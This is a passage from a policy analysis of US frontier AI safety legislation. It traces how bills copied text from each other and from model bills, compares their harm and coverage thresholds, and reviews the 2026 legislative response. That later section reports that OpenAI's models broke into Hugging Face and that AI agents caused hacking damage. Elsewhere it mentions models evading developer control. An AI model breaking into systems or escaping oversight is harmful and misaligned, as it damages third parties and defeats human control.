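In *The Legislative Influence Detector*, Burgess and colleagues (2016) used a search engine to find likely matches among state bills and then aligned them. They reported 45,405 instances of text shared between bills and 14,137 between a bill and model legislation. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law.

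*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), looked for copying in AI legislation. It compared 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress, with three model bills. One model bill reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company. The other two came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators.

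The researchers' software compared whole sentences of at least ten words, scoring each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more. Twelve bills met this test for the Lawyers' Committee text, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. Together these are at most 25 different bills, or about 1.4% of the sample.

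The closest match described was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The Workday results mostly agreed with a 2024 investigation by The Record, a news site, which found similar text in six state bills. A Connecticut bill on The Record's list fell short of the ten-sentence threshold, while an Oklahoma bill not on the list met it.

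The study provides little evidence about frontier AI bills. Brown University's *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), a related list of bills that the university assessed, includes SB 1047, but its only model bills are the same three, none of which is about frontier models. Pham and colleagues also stopped collecting bills before Wiener added safety plans to SB 53. They used only the latest version of each bill, which would hide much of the history of the RAISE Act, whose versions came from different sources. They shortened 245 long bills to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23% of the words on average, so they could have missed copied text elsewhere in those bills.

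### What text matching misses

Concept reuse is the biggest gap in text matching, because a drafter can take a rule and reword all of it. Even a small edit can lower the similarity score without changing the law much. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the subjects in its safety framework, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" them. Gluck thought the difference might have no practical effect.

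The difference helps trace SB 315, however. The Illinois General Assembly's text uses "approaches", which suggests that its drafters took this passage from California, even though they took other clauses from New York. One word is modest evidence, but a similarity score would not have shown it.

Matching also can't show whether one text was copied from another or both came from a common source, and it doesn't show which text came first. Pham and colleagues found bills from 2023 that resembled Workday's model bill, which became public only in March 2024. They could not tell whether Workday had shared its draft privately before then or had based the draft on those bills.

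Matching also doesn't show what someone persuaded legislators to remove. California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53, and New York's legislators replaced the ban on dangerous releases. A comparison of the final laws would find neither change, because the deleted text no longer appears in them.

### The chatbot bills of 2026

Industry's influence may be easier to see when it adds text to a bill. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with one that had just passed in Oregon. All six had much the same structure as Oregon's but added similar limits on companies' duties.

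Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could help companies such as Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the strictest let only the attorney general sue. Their extra rules for children applied only in carefully defined cases. Hawaii's, for example, applied only when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor.

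Six legislatures copying Oregon separately would probably not have added such similar exceptions. That makes the exceptions better evidence of coordination than the shared structure, which every state could have taken from Oregon's public text. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska and suggested changes to Hawaii's at a hearing.

Transformer did not find a model bill. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had not seen one, and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions. A lobbyist who makes the same requests in six states could produce this pattern without a template, in frontier AI bills as well.

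### Which harms count

The bills' harm definitions include more exact numbers as they develop. SB 1047's early test of "hazardous capability" covered only disasters that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final bill instead defined "critical harm," using "mass casualties" without giving a number and including "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

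| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Weapons | Crimes and cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Creation or use | Crimes by a model with limited human oversight; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Not separate |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Creation or use | Crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Not separate |
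| Michigan HB 4668 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Included | Both included | Not separate |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and Massachusetts S. 2630 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with creation or release | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Model evades its developer's or user's control |

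Michigan's figures come from MIRS. All the weapons entries cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The June RAISE Act clearly copied its autonomous crime clause from SB 1047. Both limit the clause to crimes involving "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", and both then add "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of such a crime. SB 53 replaced this clause with a short list of crimes. If a model deliberately started a fire that destroyed $2 billion of property but killed nobody, the arson would probably have counted under the older clause. Arson is not on SB 53's list, so the fire would count under that bill only if it fit another category, such as the model evading human control.

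SB 53's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" also seems to combine two earlier versions, SB 1047's "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the June RAISE Act's "no meaningful human intervention". Wiener could easily have reused the list from his own SB 1047. The source of "no meaningful" is less clear, because SB 53 was already before the legislature when New York passed its bill in June.

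SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A late California Assembly analysis lists a similar exception among the changes to SB 53, along with one for lawful federal activity. The June version of the RAISE Act lacked the information exception, but New York gained both exceptions when it adopted California's definition, which Gluck found identical in the two laws.

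Illinois's HB 3506 included loss of control months before SB 53, which CSIS credits as the first to add it. Didech later took it out of HB 3506.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a terrorist gets expert help from a model made by Tamarack, a startup, and kills 70 people with a nerve agent. In the second, a hacker directs a model made by Copperline, a large software company, to shut down a power grid, which causes $700 million in damage but no deaths or injuries. Assume for now that every bill covers both companies.

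The nerve agent attack is large enough to count under SB 53 and the three texts that share its definition. It would probably have counted as mass casualties under SB 1047. But it falls short of the thresholds in Michigan's bill and the June RAISE Act, unless enough survivors had serious injuries. So New York's definition became broader in this respect when the legislature replaced the June version, even though the new law was weaker overall.

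Only SB 1047 would have covered the attack on the grid, because it had a lower damage threshold and included cases where a model gave a human attacker precise instructions. SB 53 would not cover the attack even if it caused $2 billion in damage, because a person directed it.

### Which developers are covered

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the state bills did not keep that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its main threshold remained in state law.

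SB 1047's drafters almost certainly copied some of the order's wording. Both texts define a computing cluster as machines that are "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Two drafters working independently would be very unlikely to choose the same phrase and both numbers.

The June version of the RAISE Act kept the thresholds for computing power and cost from the final version of SB 1047. It added a rule for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs so that it has similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing costs were more than $5 million.

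CSIS thinks New York probably added this rule in response to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that only distilled models, at $8 million each, would not have been covered until its 13th.

SB 53 dropped the cost test and based its main duties on $500 million in annual revenue. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to handle dangerous models from smaller developers, without letting him add those developers to the law himself. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible because the AI Office can designate a model below the usual threshold as a systemic risk.

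Suppose Tamarack has $40 million in annual revenue and spent $150 million this year training its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Copperline has $2 billion in revenue and spent $8 million distilling a rival's frontier model with 3 × 10^24 operations. It spent little else on AI.

| Text | Main test | Tamarack | Copperline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act | 10^24 operations, or dangerous capabilities | Covered | Covered |
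| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, final text | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Frontier model, and more than $100 million spent on such models | Covered | Not covered, though its model counts as a frontier model |
| Michigan HB 4668 | $5 million on one model and $100 million in 12 months | Covered | Not covered |
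| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and S. 2630 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic duties only | Not covered |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier model and more than $50 million in revenue | Not covered | Apparently not covered |

Only the Center for AI Policy's model act would cover Copperline. If distillation gives Copperline's model nearly the same abilities as the rival's, every later text would fail to cover a dangerous model from a rich company. The revenue test does not change this, because it applies only to a company that has already passed the computing threshold.

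The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is uncertain. The latest estimates CSIS cites are from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026. They put three models above that threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. About 15 more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25, so they would cover about 18 models.

CSIS was too confident in concluding that SB 53's main duties would in practice reach only OpenAI and xAI. Epoch has to estimate the compute used in most training runs from public information, while a company knows its own total. SB 53 also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could push a model over the threshold, and it covers developers as soon as they start training a large enough model.

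### Copying, parallel drafting and unclear cases

The evidence of copying is strongest for the texts based on SB 53. The Massachusetts bill uses SB 53's title, according to BillTrack50. SB 315 may have got its title from the Illinois General Assembly's earlier *SB3312*, which has the same one. The texts also show that language was copied from Biden's order into SB 1047, and from SB 1047 into the June RAISE Act and HB 3506.

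It is still unclear how HB 3506's text reached Michigan's HB 4668. Bloomberg Government called the Michigan bill similar to New York's June bill. The two could be similar without either copying the other, because both contain ideas from SB 1047.

The $5 million tests in New York's June bill and in HB 3506 are the best candidate for parallel drafting. The tests work differently, but both use a figure just below the $6 million that DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost, so two drafters could have chosen it separately after reading the same news. They could also have discussed it, since CSIS found that many of the same groups worked on bills in several states.

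The origin of the shared $1 billion damage threshold cannot be traced from the texts, since drafters often choose round numbers. The phrase "no meaningful" in SB 53 is also too short to establish whether it came from New York. Earlier drafts or emails between the drafters could show where each came from.

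## What drafting a bill in advance gains and loses

People draft bills before legislators want them in the hope that the text will be ready when the issue gets attention. They also hope to supply technical knowledge that legislators' staff lack, hear objections while they can still fix the text, and give several states the same rules. The evidence from frontier AI bills supports some of these hopes much better than others.

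### Speed

Frontier bills have tended to pass faster over time. The table counts from the date when each measure first contained its main safety rules.

| Measure | Safety rules first appeared | Both houses passed it | Time | Governor's decision | Other likely reasons for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 29, 2024 | Over six months | Vetoed a month later | New subject, many amendments, strong industry opposition |
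| RAISE Act | March 5, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | 14 weeks | Signed six months later, after a deal to replace it | Audits and employee protections removed before the vote |
| SB 53 | July 2025 | September 2025 | About nine weeks | Signed September 29 | Senate had passed an earlier version; governor's own experts had reported |
| RAISE chapter amendment | January 6, 2026 | March 11, 2026 | Nine weeks | Signed 16 days later | Governor and legislature had already agreed on it |
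| SB 315 | May 11, 2026 | Last week of May 2026 | Under three weeks | Signed July 6 | Two enacted laws to copy; support from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The trend partly depends on where the count starts. SB 53 took eight months from its introduction in January 2025, longer than SB 1047 took. SB 315 took 16 months by the same count, because Edly-Allen put her text into a bill that had been introduced in January 2025.

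The legislative calendar also affects how quickly a bill passes. All the bills in the table except the chapter amendment passed near the end of a regular session, when legislators face a deadline. SB 315 took less than three weeks partly because Edly-Allen filed her text about three weeks before the session ended.

Weaker bills should also pass more easily, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as "narrower than its predecessor". But SB 315 was the fastest of all even though it added audits, so the two companies' support probably mattered more than how demanding the bill was.

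A finished text saves drafting time. Bores took seven months to go from his first draft to a bill, while a Massachusetts committee adapted SB 53 within weeks of Newsom signing it. But the Massachusetts Senate then took nine months to pass a version of that text. Michigan's HB 4668, also adapted from a finished text, stalled in the House, and the Center for AI Policy had two complete acts but no sponsor for either. Drafting is a small part of the time a bill needs, so a finished text helps most when legislators want to act within weeks.

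### Expertise and early objections

Few legislators' offices employ anyone who knows how to measure the computation used to train a model, or what happens when someone other than the developer retrains an open model. Outside drafters can supply this knowledge, but so can some legislators and legislative staff. Bores has a degree in machine learning, and Obernolte studied AI in graduate school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Assembly staff found the loophole in SB 1047 that would have let a developer escape its duties by copying its own model.

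Relying on outsiders is also risky when there are so few of them. Moses cites an estimate that only the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California. If that is right, an issue that one group overlooks could easily be missing from several bills.

There is better evidence that early drafts bring out useful objections. Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and reworked it over seven weeks of comments into the FRONTIER Act, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases. They narrowed its preemption of state law and closed a gap in the draft, which had put no duties on well-funded labs without revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, whose writer had complained about the gap, reports that the July bill gives every developer above the computing threshold the basic duties of publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents.

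The heavier duties now depend on spending as well as revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a level roughly five companies reach, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

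Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new version by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he backed the first draft to develop a better bill and that the process worked, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Both statements come from the sponsors' publicity, but Bullock's change of mind is still good evidence because he had criticized the draft in detail.

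Circulating a draft works less well with people who want no bill at all, such as the venture capitalists who, Bores says, ignored his drafts and then paid to fight the bill. Officials may also keep their criticisms to themselves, as Wiener says Newsom's office did before the veto. An outline such as SB 294 helps little if it leaves out the most disputed parts.

### Matching rules

New York and Illinois now have much the same rules as California because they copied a law California had already enacted, SB 53. Earlier bills varied much more, even though many of the same groups had worked on them. SB 53 became the common text because the largest companies already had to obey it. Advocates who want matching laws may gain more by getting one state to pass a law than by sending the same draft to ten states.

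Copying spreads mistakes along with rules, as Illinois showed when it took over New York's undefined "large frontier model".

### What early drafting costs

Opponents can attack a bill as soon as they can read it. *Reason* magazine attacked the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act even though it had no sponsor. A bill can also keep a bad reputation after it fails. About 18 months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* still called it "maximalist".

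Wiener replied at a conference in February 2026 that opposition is healthy and shows a bill is "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He is right that industry groups would have fought a strong bill whenever it appeared, but time helps them organize. Opponents of the RAISE Act had six months to lobby Hochul after the vote, while opponents of SB 315 had ten days between the new text and the Senate vote.

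Numbers and names in a bill also go out of date. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order. SB 1047 would have made developers consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which CSIS notes is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so anyone who revived the bill would have to update it.

Drafters can answer that a bill doesn't have to contain the details. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers to judge companies' safeguards and leaving technical standards out of the statute. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act avoids a fixed computing threshold by covering models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That definition should last longer than a fixed threshold, but a company may have to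 test its model before it knows whether the law applies. Critics of SB 1047 made a similar complaint about the bill's early determination.

SB 53's list of incidents aged worse than the rest of the bill, because it left unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Legislators had narrowed a broader list to satisfy opponents, so early drafting did not cause the problem.

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes a wider "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to address this because it makes companies produce evidence for later laws. This is a good argument for writing disclosure rules early, but a weaker one for setting detailed safety standards early.

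Outside authorship makes some people suspicious of a bill, as Pirate Wires' attack on the Center for AI Safety showed. It is hard to find a frontier bill that failed for this reason, and Newsom did not mention who wrote SB 1047 in his veto message. Suspicion is more reasonable when the drafter stands to gain. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a verifier under it, says it developed the independent verification model and has offered to help refine the FRONTIER Act. Drafters can reply that they are open about their role and that readers can check a published text for favors to its author. This is a fair answer if a group publishes its drafts and names its funders. The Center for AI Policy published its drafts but kept its individual donors' names private.

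A draft from outside may also fit badly with a state's existing law. Illinois banned private lawsuits in a law whose whistleblower clause depended on them, and Massachusetts gave the secretary of elder affairs a role in an AI fund. The legislatures' own lawyers missed these mistakes, though drafters can argue that those lawyers are responsible for catching them. Both mistakes came from adapting another state's text in a hurry. A group with months to spare could reduce this problem by writing a separate version for each state, with the right agencies and remedies.

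The last drawback is that a compromise may become the strictest law any state will pass. New York's legislature had voted to ban dangerous releases, but Hochul was able to replace the ban with California's weaker text. The failure of the strictest bills in other states also suggests this limit.

Supporters of a modest law reply that legislators can build on it. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor. Illinois required them in July, and Newsom himself asked for recommendations on them in September. Illinois therefore went further than SB 53, though SB 53 did limit how far New York went.

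### After the Hugging Face breach

Events in the second half of 2026 tested whether having a bill already drafted helps when AI gets more attention. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. More companies then disclosed incidents, a researcher resigned from Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development.

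Several measures that became news during this period had little to do with the breach. Pritzker had signed SB 315 two weeks before the disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of July 22, but its sponsors had been revising their draft since June. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, had been before the legislature since 2025. The incidents may have made it easier for him to sign, but both bills were already close to passing.

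| Measure | Date | Older text behind it | Did the incidents prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23 | June discussion draft | No; already in preparation |
| Massachusetts AI amendment | Senate passed it by July 24 | SB 53 and SB 315 | Probably not |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9 | Their own earlier versions | No; nearly finished |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | September 18 | Ideas from SB 1047 and early versions of SB 53 | Yes |
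| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | September 23 | None known | Probably |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Early October | Federal hacking law | Yes |
| Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act | Announced October 20 | None known | Probably |

Many of the first reactions in Washington did not include a bill. Representative Ro Khanna demanded criminal penalties and a ban on AI that improves itself, while Representative Ted Lieu asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the House back into session. Johnson refused to rush and warned against smothering innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

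Senate negotiators were debating a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. SB 1047 had a duty of reasonable care and New York's June 2025 bill banned dangerous releases, but there is no evidence that the senators worked from either text.

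On September 16, twenty groups wrote to the Senate asking for more than transparency. They wanted government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers included Bores and three sponsors of SB 1047 or SB 53. Those sponsors were better placed than most groups to offer senators a complete bill, but the letter stated principles without statutory language. The sponsors may have sent drafts privately.

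New bills followed within a few weeks. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In October, Warner and two other Democrats introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework with enforceable standards and continuous testing (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*).

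Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded most directly to the breach. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it had reason to know its agent could hack but failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

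The FRONTIER Act, drafted in advance, reached the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure, while Sanders's bill took nine weeks and Hawley and Murphy's about eleven. But Congress had enacted none of them by the time Newsom published his experts' report in November, so the head start had not yet made a difference. The newer bills had the advantage of being written by people who knew what had gone wrong. Hawley and Murphy could write about hacking by AI agents, while most of the older state bills concentrated on much larger disasters.

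### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom's order of September 18 told two state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes to California law by November 16. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the four proposals they had to consider:

- placing an independent verifier inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits and evaluations
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires
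- requiring a kill switch and testing regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover events like the Hugging Face attack

The order also brought forward the deadlines for SB 813 and AB 1405, but it gave developers no new duties. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

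He released the experts' 85-page report on November 18. The table compares its main proposals with earlier California bills. The descriptions of the proposals come from CalMatters and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

| November proposal | Earlier California text | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| State can order an emergency shutdown | SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut models down | Officials could give the order themselves |
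| Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment | Annual compliance audits in SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 | Outsiders would test the models too |
| Report critical incidents within 48 hours, and report more kinds of incident | 72 hours in SB 1047; longer list in the July 2025 version of SB 53 | Shorter deadline |
| Protect contractors and former employees who report dangers | SB 1047 and early versions of SB 53 covered contractors | Adds former employees |
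| State sets baseline safety standards | Developers wrote their own safety plans | New |
| State can cap the use of AI to design AI | None | New |
| Disclose computing used to automate AI development | None | New |

Four of the seven proposals revive something that Newsom had vetoed or legislators had removed from SB 53. This is good evidence that ideas from failed bills survive, but weaker evidence that anyone reused the bills' text. Newsom had told the experts to consider several of these ideas, and they could have thought of the rest themselves.

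The proposed cap on automated research would be a standby power for use when such research creates a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report as saying that the state should not impose a cap immediately. The campaign wants one now because the danger may become clear too late for officials to act.

The politics also changed quickly. On September 21, neither candidate for governor would commit to Newsom's ideas, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November, Becerra had won the election and was promising standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and power to shut models down.

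KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Newsom wanted a law within 30 days and warned that waiting for the new administration would take five or six months longer. But every pending bill died when the two-year session ended on November 30. Chris Micheli thought a special session unlikely because the new legislature would meet for about two hours on December 7 and then break until January 4, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

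On December 1, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for them. Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, mentions proposals by McNerney, for safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and by Senator Josh Becker. Moses notes that a California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would therefore take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the breach.

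### Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act

Becker's bill would make major developers devote a fixed percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. None of the main earlier bills had such a quota. Becker announced his bill four weeks before the experts reported, so he did not get the idea from their report, though he may have revised the bill since. He has to introduce it in the new session. Some accounts say he introduced it in October, but a bill introduced then would have died on November 30.

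Wolffe calls it a "pacing" bill, but it would slow non-safety research only by making it more expensive. With a 20% quota, for example, a company would have to spend 25 cents on safety for every dollar of other research. A company that already met the quota could carry on as before.

The definition of safety research will matter more than the percentage. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could count work it would have done anyway as safety research. The verifier would need a clear rule for such cases, and a few months of drafting and criticism before the bill is introduced could help a lot in writing one.

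### A strict draft or a modest law

Advocates with limited time may have to choose between keeping a strict draft ready for a crisis and passing a modest law as soon as they can. Suppose a modest law does one unit of good a year and a strict law does four. Advocates can pass the modest law now, and at the start of each year they have a 20% chance of passing the strict one. Over five years, waiting for the strict law produces about 9.2 units on average. Passing the modest law first produces about 11.9 if the chance of passing the strict one stays the same. If the modest law satisfies legislators and halves that chance, the total falls to about 8.9, slightly worse than waiting.

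These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice depends heavily on how a modest law affects the chance of a stronger one. New York's experience and OpenAI's use of the Illinois law to argue against stricter rules in Massachusetts suggest that a modest law lowers that chance. California's experience suggests that it raises it. Two of the four proposals in Newsom's September order would strengthen SB 53 by having outsiders check the documents it requires and by widening its list of incidents. In October an Assembly committee used a hearing on SB 53 to question companies about losing control of their AI agents, and its chair, Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Without SB 53, legislators would have had to create the basic reporting duties first.

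A strict draft needs someone to keep it current and to know which legislators might want it. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 act contained a power to block releases much like the one senators were discussing in September 2026, but the Center had closed 15 months earlier. Keeping all its staff until then would have cost about $2 million at its old rate of spending, though one lawyer could have kept the text current for far less. The legislature also has to be accepting bills, and California's was not in September, when alarm was at its height.

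A vetoed bill can serve the same purpose as one drafted in advance, with less work. SB 1047 is still public, as are its amendments and the arguments for and against them, and legislators have already voted for it once. Opinion has also moved toward the bill. Leathley reports that in October Anthropic wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks. In 2024, the company had objected to letting the state sue before a disaster occurred.

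A modest law depends on companies tolerating it at first and legislators revisiting it later. It should produce information that helps legislators revisit it, which is why SB 53's narrow incident list was a serious concession. The law's supporters also have to stop Congress from making it a national maximum. Wiener will soon be able to work on that himself. He won Pelosi's seat in November and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress, according to CalMatters.
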